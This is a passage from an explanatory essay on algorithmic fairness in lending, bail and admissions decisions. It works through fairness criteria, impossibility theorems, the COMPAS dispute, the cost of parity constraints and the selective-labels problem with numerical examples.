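If the lender instead rejects 209 more people in group 1, its accuracy for that group falls to 0.56, while its accuracy for group 0 stays at 0.70. With the true positive rate held at 0.391, the lender can't close this gap by changing its decisions on group 1's unqualified applicants. Even if it rejected all of them, it would be right about only 59% of the group.

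The accuracy gap under equalized odds cannot exceed the qualification gap, because TPR − TNR lies between −1 and 1. So if two groups pass qualification parity at a tolerance of 0.05, any policy that satisfies equalized odds also passes accuracy parity at 0.05.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Two well-known theorems prove that certain fairness criteria conflict, but neither is about accuracy parity. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, studied predictive parity, under which the same share v of borrowers repay in each group. For each borrower who repays, there are (1 − v)/v who default, and so

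FPR = [q/(1 − q)] × [(1 − v)/v] × TPR.

If v is the same in both groups but q differs, the groups can't have both equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates unless the lender makes no bad loans. Our lender has v = 0.9 in both groups, and q/(1 − q) is 2.03 in group 1 and 0.85 in group 0. If the true positive rates are equal, the share of unqualified people the lender accepts must be 2.4 times as high in group 1 as in group 0.

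The theorem allows equality of opportunity and predictive parity to hold together. Both hold when our lender rejects 209 more people in group 1's high band. In each group, 90% of borrowers then repay and the true positive rate is 0.391. The false positive rates differ, at 0.088 and 0.037, in the ratio the equation requires.

The same equation does yield an impossibility if we ask for accuracy parity as well. With a shared TPR and v, the share of wrong decisions in a group is

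q × [(1 − TPR) + TPR(1 − v)/v].

The first term in the bracket counts qualified people the lender refuses, and the second counts defaulters it accepts. The bracket is the same for both groups, so each group's error rate is proportional to its qualification rate. If the qualification rates differ, accuracy can be equal only when the bracket is zero, meaning the lender makes no mistakes. A lender can therefore combine equality of opportunity with either accuracy parity or predictive parity, but it can have all three only if it is always right or the groups are equally qualified.

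Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. They set three conditions. Calibration requires, for example, that 60% of the people with a score of 0.6 in each group are qualified. The two balance conditions require that qualified people have the same average score in both groups, and that unqualified people do too.

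The proof takes a few lines. Calibration implies that a group's average score equals its qualification rate. If the unqualified average x and the qualified average y, in both groups, then

(1 − q)x + qy = q

must hold for both values of q. This is a different straight line in x and y for each group, and the lines cross only at x = 0 and y = 1, where the score is a perfect prediction. The three conditions are therefore compatible only if prediction is perfect or the qualification rates are equal.

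The conflict appears in our example if we use each band's repayment chance as the score. This score is calibrated, but qualified people average 0.78 in group 1 and 0.63 in group 0. Unqualified people average 0.45 in group 1 and 0.31 in group 0.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the conditions can hold approximately only if the groups are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. But "nearly" depends on how much error we allow, so the result doesn't rule out meeting the conditions within a tolerance such as 0.05 in a particular case.

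Balance among qualified people is the score-based counterpart of equality of opportunity, and the two balance conditions together correspond to equalized odds. Both conditions can hold at once if calibration isn't required, as Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge in discussing the method of Hardt and colleagues. The theorem therefore doesn't show that equality of opportunity is unattainable or that it conflicts with accuracy parity.

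### The COMPAS scores

The dispute that led to these theorems was about the COMPAS risk scores in Broward County. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares the scores with arrests over the next two years and gives the counts for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. To put them in our terms, we can treat a low-risk label as acceptance and anyone with no new arrest as qualified. (The judge makes the actual decision, so this tests the labels and not the releases.)

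| | White | Black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualification rate | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Accuracy | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| True positive rate | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| True negative rate | 0.52 | 0.72 | −0.20 |

At a tolerance of 0.05, COMPAS passes accuracy parity and fails the other two criteria, as our lender did. Among people with no new arrest, 45% of Black defendants were wrongly scored as higher-risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among people who were arrested again, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants were wrongly scored as low-risk. These differences nearly offset each other, so the two groups have similar overall error rates.

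The word "accuracy" caused some confusion in this dispute. ProPublica reported that the algorithm correctly predicted reoffending for 59% of white and 63% of Black defendants, but those are the shares of people marked higher-risk who went on to reoffend. A third measure, the chance that the score ranks someone who reoffends as a greater risk than someone who does not, was 62.5% for white and 62.3% for Black defendants. So one measure is three points higher for white defendants, another is four points higher for Black defendants, and the third is almost the same for both.

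Northpointe (now Equivant), the company behind COMPAS, rejected the charge of bias. Its *Response to ProPublica* objects that ProPublica relied on statistics that ignore the groups' different rates of reoffending, and defends the scores on grounds of "accuracy equity and predictive parity". Predictive parity here refers to people marked higher-risk. Among those marked low-risk, 71% of white and 65% of Black defendants had no new arrest. This six-point gap would fail a tolerance of 0.05, while the four-point gap among higher-risk people would pass.

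Even the accuracy result depends on who is in the sample. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had applied its two-year cut-off only to people who did not reoffend, which left 998 too many reoffenders in the data. Removing them cuts the overall reoffending rate from 45% to 36%. The error rates for each race hardly change, but accuracy falls to 62.4% for Black defendants and rises to 68.9% for white defendants, so the gap widens from 3.2 to 6.5 points.

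This follows from the accuracy formula. COMPAS was better at recognising Black defendants who would reoffend than those who would not, and the reverse was true for white defendants. Removing reoffenders therefore lowers accuracy for Black defendants and raises it for white defendants, even though the scores don't change. The correction alone moves COMPAS from passing accuracy parity at 0.05 to failing it, while the gap in true positive rates stays at 0.21. Barenstein describes the effect on accuracy as small, which is true for the sample as a whole.

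Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues argue in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that the different rates of reoffending made the unequal errors unavoidable, because unequal error rates follow mathematically from predictive parity when reoffending rates differ. They therefore object to treating error rates as measures of bias. Their mathematics is right, but it assumes predictive parity. Someone who cares more about defendants with no new arrest could accept the theorem and give up predictive parity, which Chouldechova suggests may be the better choice in some cases.

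Chouldechova also tested whether criminal history and other characteristics account for the difference. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Adjusting for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced the ratio to 1.7.

The alternatives differ greatly in the errors they produce. Suppose we keep the predictive value of a higher-risk label at the white level of 59% and also require equality of opportunity, meaning that Black and white defendants with no new arrest have the same chance of a low-risk label. Chouldechova calculates that around 70% of Black reoffenders would then have to be labeled low-risk, up from 28%. The labels would be correct for little more than half of Black defendants, and accuracy parity would fail badly.

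The conflict is milder if we give up predictive parity. If Black defendants had the same two error rates as white defendants, the accuracy gap would be 0.12 × (0.77 − 0.52) = 0.03. Among defendants labeled higher-risk, about 70% of Black and 59% of white defendants would reoffend. These numbers are mathematically consistent, but the available data may not allow anyone to build a score with those error rates.

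Perfect prediction is not a realistic way to resolve the conflict. According to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Dressel and Farid found that COMPAS was right 65% of the time, and that 400 people recruited online were right 62% of the time after reading short descriptions of defendants. *Bias in the Machine?* therefore treats the dispute as one about which idea of fairness should govern decisions about liberty, and as one that no technical adjustment can settle.

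### One algorithm, three verdicts

Simulations by Valdrighi and colleagues allow a similar comparison in three settings. The table gives the average gaps for PPO, the algorithm trained only to maximize its own reward.

| Setting | Equality of opportunity | Accuracy parity | Qualification parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| School admission | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Recidivism | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

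The first two columns describe the same decisions. The qualification figures come from separate runs that earned almost the same rewards.

Of the three settings, lending does best on accuracy parity and worst on equality of opportunity, and recidivism does the reverse. The accuracy gaps are too similar for their order to mean much, and three settings are too few to establish a general rule. But in lending the accuracy gap is 0.04 and the opportunity gap is 0.38, and that difference is far larger than the variation between runs, which was about 0.01. An auditor who checked only accuracy would approve a lender whose qualified applicants had very different chances of a loan depending on their group.

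In the recidivism model, the FOCOPS algorithm learned to refuse everyone bail. This policy is an extreme case of the formula for equalized odds. Its true positive rate is 0 and its true negative rate is 1 in both groups, so the accuracy gap should equal the qualification gap. In the accuracy parity runs, FOCOPS again ended with exactly its starting units, which suggests that it learned the same policy, and both gaps were 0.13.

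The extra exam scores that halved PPO's accuracy gap in school admission also reduced its gap in equality of opportunity, from 0.27 to 0.15. The qualification gap barely changed, from 0.15 to 0.16. More accurate decisions can bring a policy closer to accuracy parity and equality of opportunity even when the groups remain unequally qualified.

### Changing who is qualified

All the conflicts so far depend on q1 and q0 differing, and a policy may be able to change them over time. Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, propose using this effect to remove the conflicts. "Performative" means that a policy changes the population it applies to.

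The main example is an employer hiring from an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. The employer can't observe productivity directly, so it relies on an imperfect test such as an interview and hires people who score above a cut-off, which may differ between groups. Workers know the cut-off and can improve their skills at a cost, which may also depend on their group. Each worker weighs this cost against the wage and the better chance of being hired. As older workers retire and new ones enter, the employer's cut-offs affect how skilled each group becomes.

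Somerstep and colleagues argue that an employer with enough flexibility can choose a policy that leads the groups to become equally productive. They call this "equality of responses", which amounts to qualification parity in the long run. The employer can then also achieve equal hiring rates, error rates and predictive values.

The earlier example with two equally qualified groups shows why the three criteria can hold together. In each group 60% are qualified, and the error rates are equal, so the four possible outcomes have the same shares in both groups: 48% qualified and accepted, 12% qualified and rejected, 12% unqualified and accepted, and 28% unqualified and rejected. The acceptance rate is 60% in each group, and 80% of those accepted are qualified. Any criterion that compares the groups using only these shares is therefore satisfied.

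Somerstep and colleagues require equal treatment as well as equal productivity, because an employer could make more mistakes about one group than the other even when both groups are equally productive.

However, they describe the original conflict too broadly. They say the earlier theorems show that no policy can satisfy even two of demographic parity, equalized odds and equal predictive values unless it is always right or the groups are equally qualified. But a lender that accepts everyone satisfies the first two even when the groups' qualification rates differ. This mistake doesn't affect their argument about changing the population.

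A more serious limitation is that they judge only the final state, not the steps towards it. A workforce may take decades to turn over, and until the groups are equal, job applicants still face the conflict. The employer may also need separate cut-offs for each group to reach that state, which is often illegal.

Avoiding the conflict this way also requires the decision-maker to have enough influence over who is qualified to equalise qualification rates between groups. In the lending simulation of Valdrighi and colleagues, none of the algorithms came close to equal rates, and in the model of Zhang and colleagues, cut-offs alone can never equalise the rates for some pairs of groups.

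## What each criterion makes a reward-seeking decision-maker do

Our lender can reach equality of opportunity by refusing more of group 1 or by accepting more of group 0. Either satisfies the criterion, so a lender that cares only about its reward will choose whichever reduces that reward less. Valdrighi and colleagues formulate the lender's problem as maximising expected reward while keeping |Δ| within ω. We can solve this exactly for a single round.

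### A price on the gap

The standard tool is a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which replaces a constraint with a penalty. If a regulator allows any gap but charges the lender λ for each unit of it, the lender maximises its reward minus λ times the gap. When λ is zero, the lender ignores the gap. As λ rises, more changes that narrow the gap become worthwhile, until the lender chooses to close it. The policy it then picks is also the most profitable fair policy, because no fair policy incurs a charge and the lender would have picked any that earned more.

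The charge can also be a real fine. *Impact of Fairness Regulations on Institutions' Policies and Population Qualifications* (Montaseri and Gohari, 2024) studies fines on the gap in acceptance rates. Our lender's cheapest way to narrow that gap is to refuse high-band applicants in group 1. Every ten refusals narrow it by one percentage point and cost the lender 1. A fine of 0.99 per point would change nothing, while a fine of 1.01 per point would make the lender refuse 300 people and close the gap. A fine proportional to the square of the gap would never close it completely, however large the fine, because removing the last small part would save the lender almost nothing in fines.

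### The best cut-offs

Let p be a group's share of the population (one half for each of our groups), and let s be +1 for the worse-off group and −1 for the other. In a population of N people, accepting one more applicant with repayment chance α raises the average reward by α − c divided by N. The group has Npq qualified members, so the same decision raises its expected true positive rate by α/(Npq). Under equality of opportunity, this narrows the gap if the group is worse off and widens it otherwise. Multiplying everything by N, we find that the lender accepts when

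α − c + sλα/(pq) > 0.

As long as 1 + sλ/(pq) is positive, the cut-off for α is therefore

c / (1 + sλ/(pq)).

It falls below c for the worse-off group and rises above c for the other. Both cut-offs depend on the same λ, which has to be high enough to make the true positive rates equal. If we call the cut-offs t1 and t0 and eliminate λ, we get

p1q1/t1 + p0q0/t0 = (p1q1 + p0q0)/c,

which matches Lemma 1 of Zhang and colleagues. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, give the same cut-offs for c = 1/2 and show how λ depends on the tolerance.

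Under accuracy parity, accepting an applicant is correct with probability α and refusing them with probability 1 − α, so acceptance changes the group's accuracy by (2α − 1)/(Np). The lender accepts when

α − c + sλ(2α − 1)/p > 0,

and as long as 1 + 2sλ/p is positive, the cut-off is

(c + sλ/p) / (1 + 2sλ/p).

The worse-off group's cut-off is a weighted average of c and 1/2, so it moves from c towards 1/2. The other group's cut-off moves away from 1/2. The lender makes the most correct decisions with a cut-off of 1/2, so its decisions become more accurate for the worse-off group and less accurate for the other. For example, with c = 0.8 and λ/p = 0.1, the cut-offs are 0.75 for the worse-off group and 0.875 for the other.

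For the better-off group, the denominator reaches zero at λ = p/2, and above that value the inequality reverses. If λ is high enough, the lender would accept only the people in that group who are least likely to repay, because each wrong decision would save it more in charges than it lost on the loan.

When c = 1/2, both cut-offs stay at 1/2 for any price below p/2. The lender already judges each group as accurately as its information allows, so it can reach parity only by making worse decisions about one group. With our applicants, it would accept the high and middle bands and be right about 79% of group 1 and 76% of group 0. To close the three-point gap, it could refuse 150 people in group 1's middle band or lend to 50 in its low band. Either change would cost the lender 15, because each extra mistake costs 0.5 on average.

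Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, prove a more general version. They allow any trade-off between accuracy and fairness, as long as lowering both groups' errors and narrowing the gap between those errors counts as an improvement. If the algorithm can use group membership, all the best policies give the worse-off group its lowest achievable error and differ only in how much they raise the other group's error.

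The term "overall accuracy equality" can cause confusion because Zeng and colleagues (2022) use it to mean that the sum of the true positive and true negative rates is the same for each group. By that measure, our lender's gap is 0.17, not 0.03, and the formula for the best cut-offs is different.

Qualification parity leaves both cut-offs at c, however large the fine on the qualification gap, because no decision in this round changes that gap. The lender would pay the fine like a fixed tax, without changing its policy.

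### What parity costs our lender

Without a constraint, the lender's expected reward is 70. Each high-band applicant it refuses in group 1 reduces that reward by 0.1 and the group's true positive rate by 0.9/670, so lowering the rate by one percentage point reduces the reward by about 0.74. Raising group 0's rate by one point, by lending to its middle band, reduces the reward by about 1.53. The lender therefore equalizes the rates by refusing about 209 people in group 1, which leaves it with a reward of 49.1. Accepting about 215 people in group 0 instead would leave it with 27.0.

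The cut-off formula gives the same answer. Spread over 2,000 applicants, 0.74 per point corresponds to λ = 0.037, which gives cut-offs of 0.90 for group 1 and 0.69 for group 0. Group 1's cut-off equals its high band's repayment probability, so the lender is indifferent between approving and rejecting those applicants and can choose among them by lottery. Group 0's cut-off falls from 0.80 to 0.69, but no more of its applicants get loans, because its middle band's repayment probability of 0.6 is still below the cut-off.

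The best policies generally use lotteries like this when many people share the same score, as Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) show in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*. They also prove that each further point removed from the gap loses at least as much reward as the one before, and generally more. For our lender the loss per point stays constant, because the whole adjustment takes place in one band. If the lender tolerates a gap of 0.05, it loses 3.7 less than if it closes the gap completely.

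Accuracy parity reduces the reward much less. Each high-band refusal in group 1 lowers that group's accuracy by 0.08 percentage points, so 37.5 refusals in expectation close the gap and leave a reward of 66.25. Raising group 0's accuracy instead would require 150 middle-band loans and reduce the reward by 30.

| Policy | Reward | Opportunity gap | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's own policy | 70 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
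| Equality of opportunity: refuse 209 in group 1 | 49.1 | 0 | −0.14 |
| Equality of opportunity: accept 215 in group 0 | 27.0 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Accuracy parity: refuse 37.5 in group 1 | 66.25 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Accuracy parity: accept 150 in group 0 | 40 | 0.08 | 0 |

A lender can satisfy accuracy parity or equality of opportunity in more than one way, and for each criterion, the policy that gives up less reward does worse on the other. When the lender reaches accuracy parity with that policy, it still accepts 62% of qualified people in group 1 and 39% in group 0.

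### When the cheapest policy levels down

Both of the policies that sacrifice less reward harm group 1 without helping group 0. This is called levelling down. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) attribute it to the practice of maximising accuracy subject to equality. If a measure depends only on the gap between groups, a loss for the better-off group improves it as much as an equal gain for the worse-off group, so the decision-maker chooses whichever sacrifices less reward.

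Mittelstadt and colleagues are concerned with losses that do not help the worse-off group. Refusing someone in group 1 doesn't help group 0 here, because our lender has no fixed number of loans to make. If it had to make exactly 700 loans, it would move about 106 of them from group 1's high band to group 0's middle band. Both true positive rates would be 0.53, and the reward would be 38.2. Group 1 would still lose, but group 0 would gain. School places often work like this, since a school that rejects one applicant can admit another.

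If the number of loans isn't fixed, c partly determines whether the lender reaches equality of opportunity by refusing people in group 1 or accepting people in group 0. For any c between 0.6 and 0.9, the unconstrained lender accepts only the high band. Putting cut-offs of 0.9 and 0.6 into the equation without λ gives c = 0.748. The lender loses less by refusing people in group 1 if c is above this value, and by accepting people in group 0 if it is below. At c = 0.7, the lender would lose 41.7 from the 209 refusals and only 21.5 from the 215 loans.

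The lender's choice also depends on group size. If group 0 had 100 applicants in the same proportions, the lender could raise group 0's true positive rate to match group 1's with about 21 extra loans, at a cost of 4.3, and would level up even at c = 0.8. At that value of c, it levels up as long as group 0 has fewer than about 485 applicants, so a constraint of this kind is more likely to help a disadvantaged group if the group is small.

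With finely graded scores, the lender usually does some of both. Lending to applicants just above or below c makes or loses almost no money, so the lender starts by moving both cut-offs a little. In our example, the lender does only one or the other because there are only three score bands.

### Adding a floor

To prevent levelling down, a rule has to constrain each group's rate as well as the gap between groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, which set a floor for every group's rate. The table shows the most profitable policy under different combinations of equality and a floor on the true positive rate.

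| Requirement | Group 1's rate | Group 0's rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality only | 0.391 | 0.391 | 49.1 |
| Equality and a floor of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40.6 |
| A floor of 0.5 only | 0.672 | 0.5 | 53.3 |
| Equality, with neither rate below its original level | 0.672 | 0.672 | 27.0 |

A floor of 0.5 without equality is better than equality alone for the lender and for qualified people in both groups. The same is true of any floor between 0.391 and about 0.527. The 0.5 floor leaves a gap of 0.17 between the groups, so someone who values equality for its own sake could still object.

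A floor can also make parity impossible. At c = 1/2, our lender already has the highest accuracy it can reach for each group, 0.79 and 0.76, so if neither may fall, no policy can make them equal. A floor also protects only the utility it refers to, which here is accuracy. At c = 0.8, the lender could make the 150 middle-band loans in group 0 and satisfy accuracy parity without lowering either group's accuracy, although about 60 of those borrowers would default.

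*Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) instead discards every policy that could be improved for one group without harming the other, then selects the least unfair of those that remain. This rules out levelling down, but the method needs a limit on costs or places. Without such a limit, if we counted only the applicants' acceptance rates, the one policy left for our lender would be to accept all 2,000, at a loss of 470.

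### Cut-offs that depend on the group

The formulas above give each group its own cut-off. Jabbari and Wang also find a separate cut-off for each group, even though their criterion compares average scores after the decision.

The law often forbids cut-offs that differ by group. American courts apply heightened scrutiny to government policies that explicitly use race or sex, and a 2023 Supreme Court ruling bars colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, 2023). Zhang and colleagues assume that policies can depend on the group because this makes exact parity possible. They expect that a decision-maker who must use one policy for all groups will typically reach only approximate parity.

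Suppose our lender can see only the credit band. If it accepts the whole high band in both groups, it can close the opportunity gap only by lending to everyone else as well, which loses money. Accepting part of the high band and balancing it with loans to lower bands also loses money. The most profitable policy with exact equality of opportunity is therefore to refuse all 2,000 applicants. With a tolerance of 0.05, the lender could accept about 18% of the high band in both groups by lottery, for a reward of 12.5.

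Accuracy parity is easier to meet without using group membership. The lender can refuse one in eight high-band applicants in both groups, which lowers accuracy to 0.68 for each and leaves a reward of 61.25. But group 0 loses 25 loans, even though the change is meant to be fair to group 0. Liang and colleagues call inputs like our credit bands "group-skewed", because even the rule that is most accurate for group 0 is more accurate for group 1. With such inputs, someone who cares enough about the gap may prefer a policy that raises both groups' errors. If the algorithm could use group membership, a better policy would always be available.

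Leaving out group membership does not guarantee a common standard either. Corbett-Davies and colleagues discuss a model that predicts diabetes from age and body mass index. Asian Americans have a higher risk than white Americans with the same values, so screening everyone whose predicted risk is at least 1.5% in effect applies a cut-off of 1% to white patients and 3% to Asian patients. Adding race to the model would make the cut-offs equal, whereas our lender would use group membership to make them different.

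### Policies that everyone could improve on

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also use diabetes screening to argue against parity itself. With accurate risk estimates and a common cut-off of 1.5%, doctors would screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. Cut-offs of 2.2% for Asian Americans and 1% for white Americans would bring both rates to 75%. If 1.5% correctly balances the benefits and drawbacks for patients, nobody gains from this change. Some Asian Americans would miss a test worth having, and some white Americans would have one whose drawbacks outweigh its expected benefit.

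This case is simple because doctors and patients want the same thing and there are enough tests for everyone. College admissions are harder because places are limited and the admissions committee wants both a well-prepared class and more students from a disadvantaged group. Committee members may disagree about how much each aim matters. A policy is *strongly Pareto dominated* if another policy that stays within the number of available places is better according to every member.

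Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated admissions with a million applicants and places for a quarter of them. They tested five causal fairness criteria, such as counterfactual equalized odds, which applies equalized odds to whether a student would graduate if admitted. Under each criterion, every permitted policy admitted a less prepared and less diverse class than some other policy would have.

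They then proved that this happens for almost every distribution of applicants under several of these criteria, including counterfactual equalized odds. "Almost every" is a technical term meaning that a distribution drawn at random has no chance of being an exception. An appendix extends the result to ordinary equalized odds.

The idea behind the proof is to count equations and unknowns. A policy that no alternative dominates must use a cut-off for each group, as *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) also shows, so two groups give two unknowns. Filling the available places imposes one equation, and equalized odds adds two more, one for the qualified and one for the unqualified. Three equations in two unknowns have a solution only by coincidence.

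The theorem does not apply to demographic parity, equality of opportunity or accuracy parity, because each adds just one equation. These criteria may still rule out every undominated policy in some problems. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that a version of predictive parity, which also adds just one equation, leads to dominated policies in a common kind of admissions problem.

The theorem's assumptions also limit what it says about fairness:

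- "Everyone" means the people choosing the policy, not the applicants. A rejected student might prefer the dominated policy.
- The committee members must agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants within each group. They may disagree about how to weigh one group against another, but the theorem leaves out anyone who cares about the gap itself.
- The value of admitting someone must depend only on what the college knows at the time, not on whether they later graduate. The authors prove a version without this restriction for one family of distributions, and the general case is open.
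- Scores must vary continuously. In our example, hundreds of applicants share each repayment chance, so the theorem does not cover it.
- Parity must be exact. Corbett-Davies and colleagues say that the spirit of their critique also applies to approximate parity, but a tolerance replaces equations with ranges, and counting equations then no longer proves the result.

The theorem does not cover our lender, but we can check its policies directly. Refusing 209 people in group 1 is worse than the original policy for the lender and for group 1, and no better for group 0. If the lender instead accepts 215 more people in group 0, it gives up 43. If qualified applicants benefit from a loan, it can recover that 43 only by making qualified people in at least one group worse off.

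## Measuring the gaps when outcomes are hidden or changed by the decision

Every gap so far is calculated from the labels of all 2,000 applicants, including the 1,300 the lender refused. A real lender would have labels for only the 700 applicants it lent to. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, describes this as the selective labels problem, in which nobody observes the outcome under one of the two possible decisions. Courts face it with defendants they detain, and employers with candidates they reject.

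### Checking only the borrowers

The easiest response is to treat the accepted people as if they were the whole population. This is usually called the "known good-bad" approach (*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, 2021). As we saw, all three gaps are zero among our lender's borrowers, although the real gaps are 0.21, 0.03 and 0.28.

The measured gaps of zero in qualification and accuracy depend on which applicants the lender accepted. The share of borrowers who repay is q × TPR divided by the group's acceptance rate. A lender can equalise this share by picking equally safe borrowers from each group, however many good applicants it refuses. The measured gap in equality of opportunity is zero under any policy that accepts at least one qualified person in each group.

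In the lending simulation of Valdrighi and colleagues, two algorithms designed to limit unfairness, POCAR and ELBERT, measured equality of opportunity only among borrowers. The measured gap was always zero, so the fairness penalty never applied. Their true gaps averaged 0.37 and 0.30, compared with 0.38 for the algorithm optimized only for reward. A version of POCAR with access to every label reduced the gap to 0.05.

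The error can also be small. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) studied 595,186 bail cases in New York City. They trained an algorithm to recommend release or detention, then compared its recommendations for white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest). After correcting for the hidden outcomes, they found that it recommended release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants. The estimate from only the defendants whom judges had released was 1.2 points lower.

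New York was probably a favourable case. Judges there released 73% of defendants, so most outcomes were visible, whereas our lender sees 35% of its outcomes. Our lender is also checking its own decisions, while the researchers were testing a new algorithm on people whom judges had selected.

### Filling in the missing labels

Lenders often use "reject inference", which means estimating what refused applicants would have done. In the version that Valdrighi and colleagues analyse, borrowers keep their true labels and everyone else gets a predicted label Ŷ. The completed label is

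Ỹ = AY + (1 − A)Ŷ.

For each group, let r be the rejection rate and ε the mean prediction error among rejected people, E[Ŷ − Y | A = 0]. A positive ε means that the predictor is too optimistic about them. Errors occur only among the rejected, so the measured qualification rate is q + rε. Measured accuracy moves the opposite way, because each extra rejected person whom the predictor expects to repay turns an apparently correct refusal into an apparent mistake. The true positive rate has the number of qualified people in its denominator, so the predictor's error multiplies it by

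κ = 1 − rε / P(Ỹ = 1).

The measured gaps are therefore:

- qualification parity: Δ + (r¹ε¹ − r⁰ε⁰)
- accuracy parity: Δ − (r¹ε¹ − r⁰ε⁰)
- equality of opportunity: κ¹TPR¹ − κ⁰TPR⁰

Here Δ is the true gap for the criterion in question, and the raised numbers mark the groups.

Suppose the predictor's estimates of the repayment rate are right on average for group 1 but 0.10 too low for group 0. The lender refused 800 people in group 0, of whom 280 would have repaid. The predictor estimates only 200, so group 0 appears to have 380 qualified people when it has 460. The table also shows the opposite error.

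| Predictor's view of rejected people in group 0 | Qualification gap | Accuracy gap | Opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too pessimistic (ε⁰ = −0.10) | 0.29 | −0.05 | 0.20 |
| Right on average | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Too optimistic (ε⁰ = 0.10) | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.34 |

The pessimistic predictor makes group 0 look less qualified and better treated than it is. Eighty wrong refusals now count as correct, so group 0 seems to have the higher accuracy. Its measured true positive rate rises from 0.39 to 0.47 because those 80 people no longer count as qualified. If the predictor predicted that no rejected person would repay, both groups' true positive rates would be 1, as they are when we look only at borrowers.

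In every row, the qualification and accuracy gaps add up to 0.24. A group's qualification rate plus its accuracy equals 2P(A = 1, Y = 1) + P(A = 0), which doesn't involve hidden labels, so a lender can calculate the sum of the two gaps exactly from its own records. It needs the predictor only to estimate how much of the sum belongs to each gap. Because the sum is fixed, any prediction error that shrinks one gap enlarges the other.

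Even equal errors in both groups can distort the measured accuracy gap. If the predictor underestimated the probability of repayment by 0.10 for rejected people in both groups, it would shift measured accuracy by 0.05 in group 1 and 0.08 in group 0, because the lender rejects more of group 0. The measured gap would then be zero.

### Buying labels with random loans

Valdrighi and colleagues show that, for qualification parity and accuracy parity, the true gap is at most ω if the measured gap and the bias r¹ε¹ − r⁰ε⁰ are each at most ω/2 in absolute value. At a tolerance of ω = 0.05, both limits are 0.025. The bias in our example is 0.08, so a small measured gap would not guarantee that the true gap is within the tolerance.

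For equality of opportunity, the bias uses rε/P(Ỹ = 1) in place of each rε, and both limits are multiplied by 1 − v, where v is the larger of the two ratios. For the optimistic predictor in the table, v is 0.08/0.54, or about 0.15, which lowers the limits to 0.021.

The lender can't check the bias directly, because ε depends on labels it doesn't have. It can estimate ε by accepting at random some people it would otherwise refuse. Suppose it lends to one in ten applicants in the middle and low bands. In group 0 this means 30 people in the middle band and 50 in the low band, each representing nine others in the same band. About 28 of the 80 repay, so the expected number who would have repaid among the 720 people still rejected is 9 × 28 = 252. Statisticians call this inverse propensity weighting, because people with a low chance of acceptance get a high weight.

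The random loans needed to get these labels lose 36 in group 0 and 18 in group 1, out of an expected reward of 70. Lending to one in fifty would lose only 10.8 in total, but each borrower would then have to represent 49 others.

Reweighting also assumes overlap, which means that anyone the lender might reject must have had some chance of acceptance, now or under an earlier policy. Our lender's original rule violates this assumption because nobody in the middle or low band ever gets a loan. A rule like that can also keep a lender from discovering a mistake. If the lender believes that a band repays 70% of the time when the true rate is 90%, it refuses the whole band and never sees the repayments that would correct its estimate.

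*Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) proves that learning with strict cut-offs can fail in this way even when the best policy is a strict cut-off. In its experiments, starting with a very high cut-off led to nearly useless decisions no matter how much data the lender collected. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore argue for policies that accept some people at random.

Lenders that rely on old records must also assume that the recorded features capture everything that affected both the decision and repayment. If loan officers refused some applicants because of something said in an interview, borrowers and refused applicants with the same score may differ, and reweighting by score won't correct for that. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) use this assumption and overlap to identify the trade-off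 between fairness and accuracy exactly. Without any restriction on how the decision-maker selected people, they derive bounds on it.

For our lender, the bounds on the qualification gap are too wide to be useful. Group 1's qualification rate could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.95 and group 0's from 0.18 to 0.98, so the gap could be anywhere from −0.53 to 0.77. But when fairness means demographic parity, Liu, Molinari and Velez can still sometimes construct an algorithm that is at least as fair as the current one and more accurate for both groups, whatever the missing labels are.

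### The remedy in simulations

Valdrighi and colleagues combine these ideas in an algorithm called SELLF. It trains a predictor on reweighted labels and penalises the policy when the measured gap exceeds ω/2. It also penalises large weights, which leads the policy to accept more people of the kinds it has rarely accepted. The table compares SELLF's average true gaps with those of PPO, which optimises only for reward.

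| Setting | Equality of opportunity | Accuracy parity | Qualification parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 0.38 → 0.03 | 0.04 → 0.07 | 0.42 → 0.42 |
| Recidivism | 0.09 → 0.04 | 0.09 → 0.05 | 0.13 → 0.13 |
| School admission | 0.27 → 0.04 | 0.06 → 0.05 | 0.15 → 0.12 |

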